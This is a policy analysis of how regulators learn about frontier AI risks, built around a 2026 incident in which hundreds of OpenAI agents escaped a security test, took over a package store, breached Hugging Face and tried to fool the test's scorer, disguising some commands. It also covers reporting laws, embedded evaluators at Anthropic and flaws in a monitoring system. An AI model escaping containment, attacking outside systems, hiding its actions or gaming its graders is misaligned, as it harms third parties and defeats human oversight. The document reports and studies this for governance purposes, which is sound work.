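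On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day OpenAI told the store's maker about the flaw, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

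On 8 July the agents found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. It connected this activity with the break-in and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

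Two days later it was still unclear whether OpenAI had notified any US federal agency. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office.

Much of what outsiders now know about the agents' behaviour comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*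 (2026). The investigators also revised the likely motive, finding that the agents seemed to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, more than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they were trying to get the answers, a company could solve the problem by restricting access to them. Agents that try to deceive whatever is grading them could undermine many other tests, and a regulator would want to know whether other labs' models do the same.

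The investigation had limits that a regulator should keep in mind. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the incidents in training in May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the scope also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they mark. The first datasets were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller one after the investigators pointed this out. The investigators acknowledge that knowing a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

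No regulator could have known during the break-in that OpenAI's agents were behind it, because OpenAI did not know either, which Fortune (2026) lists among the main findings of the company's report. OpenAI's incident leaders could not have told a regulator that the agents' message board was significant, because they had not understood this themselves. The number of agents and their apparent motive emerged only in late August, more than six weeks after the attack. The public record still does not show whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the internal model that did most of the damage, which determines whether SB 53 covers that model.

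### Which laws covered it

California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As the Institute for Law & AI reads it, three of the four categories in the law's definition require physical harm to have occurred already, and nobody was hurt. The fourth, deception, applies only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents breaking into another company and experimenting with false transcripts might well meet that description, but the institute argues that no developer could judge this with confidence.

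European law covered the incident only if read broadly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written before the chapter on general-purpose models, and its reference to "property" seems to mean physical objects. If so, a cyberattack that destroys nothing physical would not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

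Whether the Act applied also depended on which model was involved. Its duties attach to models on the EU market, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy institute CEP, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the incident could still fall within the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in began, also took part. An incident counts if a model contributed even indirectly. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, by Greenblatt's estimate. If OpenAI had run the test with the internal model alone, its duty to report would have been much easier to dispute.

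The timing of reports matters as much as which incidents the laws cover. If all the laws had applied to the break-in and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. All three deadlines fall after OpenAI's public announcement, so the reports might have added detail but would have given no warning.

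Reports of the earlier signs could have done more. If California had required a report when the internal team saw agents on the internet around 26 May, it would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour rule, eight days before the agents escaped again. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. An official might not have seen the danger in such a report, since OpenAI's own responders had not, but having to write one would have forced someone at the company to ask what the agents were doing.

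### Why developers report less than they know

Incidents of this kind are more common than official reports suggest. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has described agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Most of these incidents are near misses that harm nobody outside the company. Aviation safety relies on this kind of evidence, but SB 53's reporting requirements mostly exclude it.

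Two other OpenAI cases show how uncertain the European duty to report is in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI attributes the silence at least partly to doubt about what the law covers. That seems fair, given how much interpretation the Hugging Face case required.

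OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers had found the incident, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A reporting duty that starts when a developer discovers an incident doesn't cover incidents the developer misses, so it slightly rewards poor monitoring.

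Fear of liability gives developers another reason to stay silent. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had published a report conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The suit may be fully justified, but lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a candid account can be used against the company that publishes it.

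A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation could be. Suppose that an incident, once known, costs a developer $50 million in lawsuits, lost customers and stricter oversight. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody else reveals the incident, in which case it pays the $50 million and a fine as well. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so for a single violation:

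Expected cost of silence = 0.2 × ($50 million + $1 million) = $10.2 million

Reporting costs the full $50 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, the fine alone would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. If the chance were 90%, a fine of about $5.6 million would be enough. These figures are invented, and a real developer also cares about its reputation for honesty and what its staff will tolerate. But the example suggests why OpenAI's disclosure in July is weak evidence that developers will report incidents in general. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI probably had little chance of keeping its part secret.

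SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that a developer complies, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so the state depends on press reports, tips from staff and its Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders can partly police the law's public requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. But a watchdog has no way to notice that a company never sent a confidential document.

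### Test results that do not compare

Test results reach regulators before anything has gone wrong, so they may be the most useful data regulators receive. But the same result may mean different things at different developers. California's law, for example, leaves each large developer to describe its own approach to assessing catastrophic risk.

Small choices in how a developer tests a model can determine whether the model is reported as crossing a capability threshold. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts, a developer that gives it one attempt per task will report a success rate of 5%, while a developer that gives it 20 attempts and counts any success will report 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the threshold is 50%, the first developer can truthfully report that the model is below it, and the second that the same model is above it. Computation, the tools available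 to the model and the safeguards in force during the test can have similar effects. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do, which a test of the released product would not measure.

The European code partly standardises the conditions for testing. It says evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to versions of the model with minimal safeguards, enough computing power and staff, and adequate time before release, with a recommended minimum of 20 business days. This makes careless testing harder to defend, but two careful labs can still use different tasks and scoring. To compare their results, a regulator would need both labs to run some of the same tests and record how they ran them.

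Even a shared test may measure ability poorly. A model can score too low because the testers did not know how to get its best performance or because some tasks were impossible, and too high because it had seen the answers in training or found a way to cheat. Both kinds of error appeared in ExploitGym, where agents given accidentally broken tasks worked together to trick the scorer. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

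### Proposals for better reports

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A state executive order has since directed officials to recommend amendments, including a wider definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI first recommends replacing judgements about risk with observable events as the trigger for reporting. A developer would have to report whenever a model evaded its controls, carried out a cyberattack on its own or damaged critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. It would also have to report the theft of unreleased weights.

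The institute would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training, not only those above 10^26 operations. It would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid the duty by not looking for them. The state could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence for five years. Each of these changes would have mattered in the Hugging Face case.

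Near misses are harder to define. For the EU, the institute proposes that developers report those that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, though it criticises a similar phrase in California's law as too uncertain for a developer to apply. Its advice to California handles the problem better by combining the list of observable events with a separate duty to report anything the developer considers important to public safety. A wide definition would bring in many trivial reports that somebody would have to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts from a single incident and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

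Protecting developers who report would reduce what they lose by doing so. In the calculation above, a developer would prefer to report once reporting cost it less than $10.2 million, even with no increase in the fine. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school argues that policy should put rapid disclosure first, and that rules which discourage voluntary reports could leave government less informed. The European code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further with a safe harbour from sanctions like the one for pilots, or at least a promise that the AI Office will treat developers who report everything as acting in good faith.

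A complete safe harbour would be too generous, because a developer could run reckless tests and then escape all liability by reporting them. A narrower protection could stop officials from using the report itself as evidence, or waive the penalty for unintentional lapses that a developer reports promptly. Either version could leave victims free to sue over the conduct. Such protection would have made an honest report less risky for OpenAI, though it would not have removed every risk of a lawsuit.

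Regulators also need to pass on what they learn. California may share reports with the federal government, "appropriate" state agencies and, arguably, other states, but not with other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. The Institute for Law & AI recommends confidential alerts to those developers and anonymised findings for the public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential reports to regulators in other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no frontier AI law and no way to make developers report to it might then still receive a warning.

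Such a channel would spread reports quickly but would not expand what developers have to report. Because the three state laws define incidents in nearly the same way, an event that falls outside one definition will probably fall outside the others too. European reports could fill some of the gap because they cover cybersecurity breaches and explain root causes. Article 78 of the AI Act lets European regulators share confidential information with American ones.

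## Outside evaluators and supervisors inside the companies

Reporting duties depend on what a developer notices and understands, and OpenAI misread the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. Continuous supervision relies less on the company's judgement because outsiders examine its systems and records year-round and choose their own questions. American regulators supervise large banks and nuclear plants this way. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began a voluntary version with METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose staff had also investigated the July incident.

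### How supervision differs from reports and audits

In a periodic report, a company answers fixed questions on fixed dates. It knows the questions in advance, so it can prepare good answers while the real problem is something the questions don't cover. An auditor who visits once can investigate beyond those answers, but the findings describe the company as it was during the visit. They may be out of date a week later if the lab starts using a stronger model in its own research.

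Supervisors can also demand information that standard forms don't cover, including internal documents and conversations with staff. They can choose what to investigate and how hard to press the company afterwards. They usually start by asking how the company manages its risks, then examine the underlying data if an answer looks wrong. At a lab, they might read the alerts from its monitoring tools every week and occasionally rerun a safety test that had a surprising result.

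If a supervisor had been following OpenAI in this way, he or she might have misjudged the alert of 27 June 2026, as OpenAI's own responders did. But the supervisor could have asked why the responders let the test continue, and asked again on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of the package store. To answer, someone at OpenAI would have had to find out what the agents were doing.

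### Banks, nuclear plants and securities trades

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Each team reads daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, meets everyone from directors to business specialists, and learns how that one institution operates. This model suits frontier AI in some ways, because only a handful of American companies work at the frontier, their systems are complicated, and conditions can worsen between scheduled inspections.

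Bank supervisors, however, can use agreed measures of risk, such as value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. Nobody has an equivalent for the chance that a lab loses control of a model. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence, as scientists do. A supervisor at a lab would therefore do more research and less checking than one at a bank.

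Bank supervisors also learned from the 2008 financial crisis that a team devoted to one company can miss dangers that arise between companies. They responded with stress tests and "horizontal" examinations, which put the same question to several banks at once. Horizontal examinations would be especially useful for AI because labs' own test results are hard to compare.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the power plants they oversee. They need to be on site because much of what they inspect is physical equipment. Most of the evidence at a lab is logs, test results and messages, which a supervisor could in principle read remotely, as British bank supervisors often do. The main exception is close study of a model's weights, which supervisors should do on the company's premises and machines to avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

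Automated surveillance of securities trades comes closest to real time. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body overseen by the federal securities regulator, uses software to search reports of all trades on US securities markets for signs of manipulation, which is possible because the reports follow a standard format. Labs could send regulators a similar feed of their computing use or of alerts from their internal monitors. But the feed would cover only what its designers had thought to include, and few of them would have included notes that agents leave one another in a software store.

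A feed of alerts would also depend on the quality of the lab's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

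### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's, who check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic would start alone, and he asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. The commitment was the first step in a wider plan to slow the industry down.

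On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

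The earlier terms were much tighter. Before the new arrangement, METR had agreed to review the risk that Anthropic's models act against their users' or developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. It published the result, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use its veto and required no redactions.

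| Arrangement | Who looks | What they can see | Whom they tell | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | Company staff | Whatever the form asks about | The regulator | The regulator may open an investigation |
| One-time audit | A visiting auditor | Records within an agreed scope | Usually the company, sometimes the regulator or public | Depends on who receives the findings |
| Bank supervision | A dedicated team of officials | Almost any document, and staff at every level | Their agency, in confidence | The agency can order the bank to end a practice |
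| Resident nuclear inspection | Officials with offices at the plant | The plant and its records | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission can order a shutdown |
| Trade surveillance | Software, with staff to follow up | Every reported trade | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | The authority can fine or bar brokers |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff of a nonprofit | Extensive internal data | The public, after redactions | Anthropic decides |

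Amodei's arrangement resembles bank supervision in its access but differs in the last two columns of the table. No public authority receives what METR sees, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a federal law on frontier AI with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. Such a law could change both of these limits.

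### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most detailed product of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examines how much AI was speeding up the research that produces more capable AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

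METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Based on this and on evidence METR could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

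Inside access improved the estimate of how fast AI was progressing. METR had scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and dated each model by the day it became available to most employees. The newer internal models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. With only the public models, an outsider could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate.

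The number is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the benchmark estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper.

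METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the current pace is twice the old one and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

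In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 is plausible, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea may still fail. The gap is also a reason why a regulator should not rely on staff surveys. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and coarse survey.

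Outsiders cannot check much of the November assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR concluded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

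### What the August risk report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

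The public sentence was therefore true of the central estimate but understated how much acceleration Anthropic's own data allowed for. The difference matters because a factor of two is also the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety framework. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

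Shortly before METR published, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's project or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic soon confirmed that it had, in an amended filing on 10 November. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have hastened the confirmation, but Anthropic's earlier filing shows that it was already close to the same conclusion.

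In this episode, the gap between 1.97 and 2 was far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If a law used an automatic trigger, whoever chose the method of analysis could therefore largely decide whether the trigger fired. The law would need to specify the method in advance or give that choice to someone other than the developer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October the three published an open letter denying mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

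Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, without giving further detail. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

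OpenAI gave a different account the next day, saying an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not describe the violations. The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and a researcher may honestly misjudge what they are allowed to share.

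The dispute could discourage openness whichever account is correct. Employees who do not know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. SB 53 protects warnings to certain public authorities, but METR is not one of them. A lab that hosts evaluators could reduce the doubt by stating in writing what staff may tell them. It could also promise not to punish honest answers to evaluators' questions, and a legislature could make that promise binding.

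### Secrecy, cost, dependence and power

Companies reasonably object that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that gave it paid access to public models, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If evaluators work on company equipment, as the METR team at Anthropic does, less material has to leave the company.

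Secrecy also limits what the public learns. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because labs learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. These aims conflict when the same finding would help a rival both improve its safety practices and go faster. Regulators could avoid part of this conflict by receiving the full version in confidence, as bank supervisors do. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the unredacted report. Giving a regulator the legal right to see such reports would be more dependable than subpoenaing each one.

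Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Placing 20 people at each of five labs would require 100 people. At $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, which is little compared with the billions a lab commits to one data centre. The labs could pay this through fees, as supervised banks often do. Finding 100 people with the right skills would be harder. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Most people with that expertise work for the labs or know people who do.

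One objection is that evaluators come to depend on the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that many people at METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

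METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and drawn attention to the redactions, which counts in its favour. But METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Dependence on access may be harder to fix than dependence on money, because a donor can replace lost fees but only the lab can grant access.

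Bank regulators can limit such closeness by moving supervisors to another institution every few years, making them wait before taking a job at a company they supervised, and having a second agency review their work. AI evaluators could adopt all three measures, though rotation is difficult when so few people are qualified. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so it can compare companies. But if every lab chose METR, their evaluations would all tend to miss the same problems. Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, which may give labs more evaluators to choose from.

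SE Gyges' other main complaint, that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, is the hardest to answer. METR could not insist on the check of Anthropic's compute once the company had dropped it. Publishing gives an evaluator some influence, especially over a company that advertises its caution, but much less over one that doesn't mind criticism or never lets an evaluator in. A law could give evaluators a right of access and require them to report serious dangers to an official who can order a delay. Even an official with that power may not use it, however. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks.

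### How close this comes to real time

METR published its assessment seven days after finishing its work at Anthropic, which is quick for a study of that size. Its review of the August risk report, which covered models as they stood on 15 July, did not appear until 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use can also lag, because a danger that arises just after one summary may go unreported for three months.

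Evaluators with employee-like access can learn of a problem much sooner, perhaps on the same day as staff. But as Brinsa notes, METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models during the assessment and worked from records and interviews. Even with inside access, its information was therefore partly second-hand. No regulator receives a continuous feed from a frontier lab comparable to the one for securities trades. The easiest improvement would be to require embedded evaluators to report serious findings to a named public authority within a few days. The full report and any argument about redactions could come later.

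## Who can change the rules, and how fast

A warning from an evaluator inside a lab has no legal effect until someone with legal authority acts on it. That person can change a requirement for every developer or issue an order to one developer under existing law. An order is usually quicker, but it doesn't change the duties of that developer's rivals.

### The EU's threshold, panel and code

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold without a new law. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are both grounds for changing it. The Commission can add benchmarks to the test for systemic risk in the same way.

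*Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by the member states. Once it adopts the change, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months. The change takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both say they won't. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, which gives the Commission a reason to settle disagreements before it acts. These time limits start only after the Commission adopts the change, and it has no deadline for doing so.

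The Commission can act more quickly on a single model by designating it as a systemic risk, even if the developer used less computation than the threshold. According to Mishcon's *Article 52*, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It applies criteria in an annex, which it can also update by delegated act. For a very capable model trained with little computation, designation is more useful than lowering the threshold, which would also bring in hundreds of ordinary models.

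The panel consists of at most 60 experts who serve renewable two-year terms and have no ties to AI companies that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to vote for the alert and give reasons. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks begin when the evidence arrives.

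If a third of the panel's members agree, the member leading a task can also ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer. The office can refuse, for instance if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. Independent scientists can therefore start a case, but they depend on officials to obtain inside data and to take any action.

The code of practice contains most of the detail about how developers should test and report, and it changes by a looser process. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with the rules can justify an update, and the office can issue guidance in the meantime.

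Signatories do not have to accept an updated code. The Commission invites them to sign the new version, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. A lab that withdraws must still comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information because the office will know less about its methods. The Commission could also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, according to ai-act-law.eu. It would have to consult a committee of member states, but would not need a new law.

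### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). According to Stan, it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Together, these powers let officials decide what a vague duty means for a particular company without changing the general rules.

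The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was following up, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

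On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission opens proceedings in December, the formal case will have started more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and any finding or penalty would come later.

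The companies may also have a defence. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have few powers over any model that a lab uses only internally, however dangerous it is.

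Staffing also limits what the office can do. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, ask for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

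### California, New York and the size of fines

California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first annual report on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider the thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of industry and academics, and whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would cover it.

Only California's legislators can act on the report. If they immediately took it up and passed an ordinary bill, the new definition would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report. An urgent bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house votes for it, but a contested definition would probably not get that much support. Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment expect California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape its approach for years.

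New York has given more of the rulemaking to an agency. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations to carry out the law. An agency in New York ordinarily publishes a proposed regulation and gives the public at least 60 days to comment. In an emergency it can adopt a regulation immediately, but the regulation lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it or completes the ordinary procedure. The office can therefore revise the details of a duty within months. It cannot contradict the definitions in the Act, so New York shares some of California's difficulty.

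The maximum fines differ far more than the procedures. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report an incident, reporting cost less than staying silent only if the fine was above $200 million. The EU could impose such a fine on any company with a turnover above roughly $6.7 billion, but neither state could do so for a single violation.

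### The White House Accord

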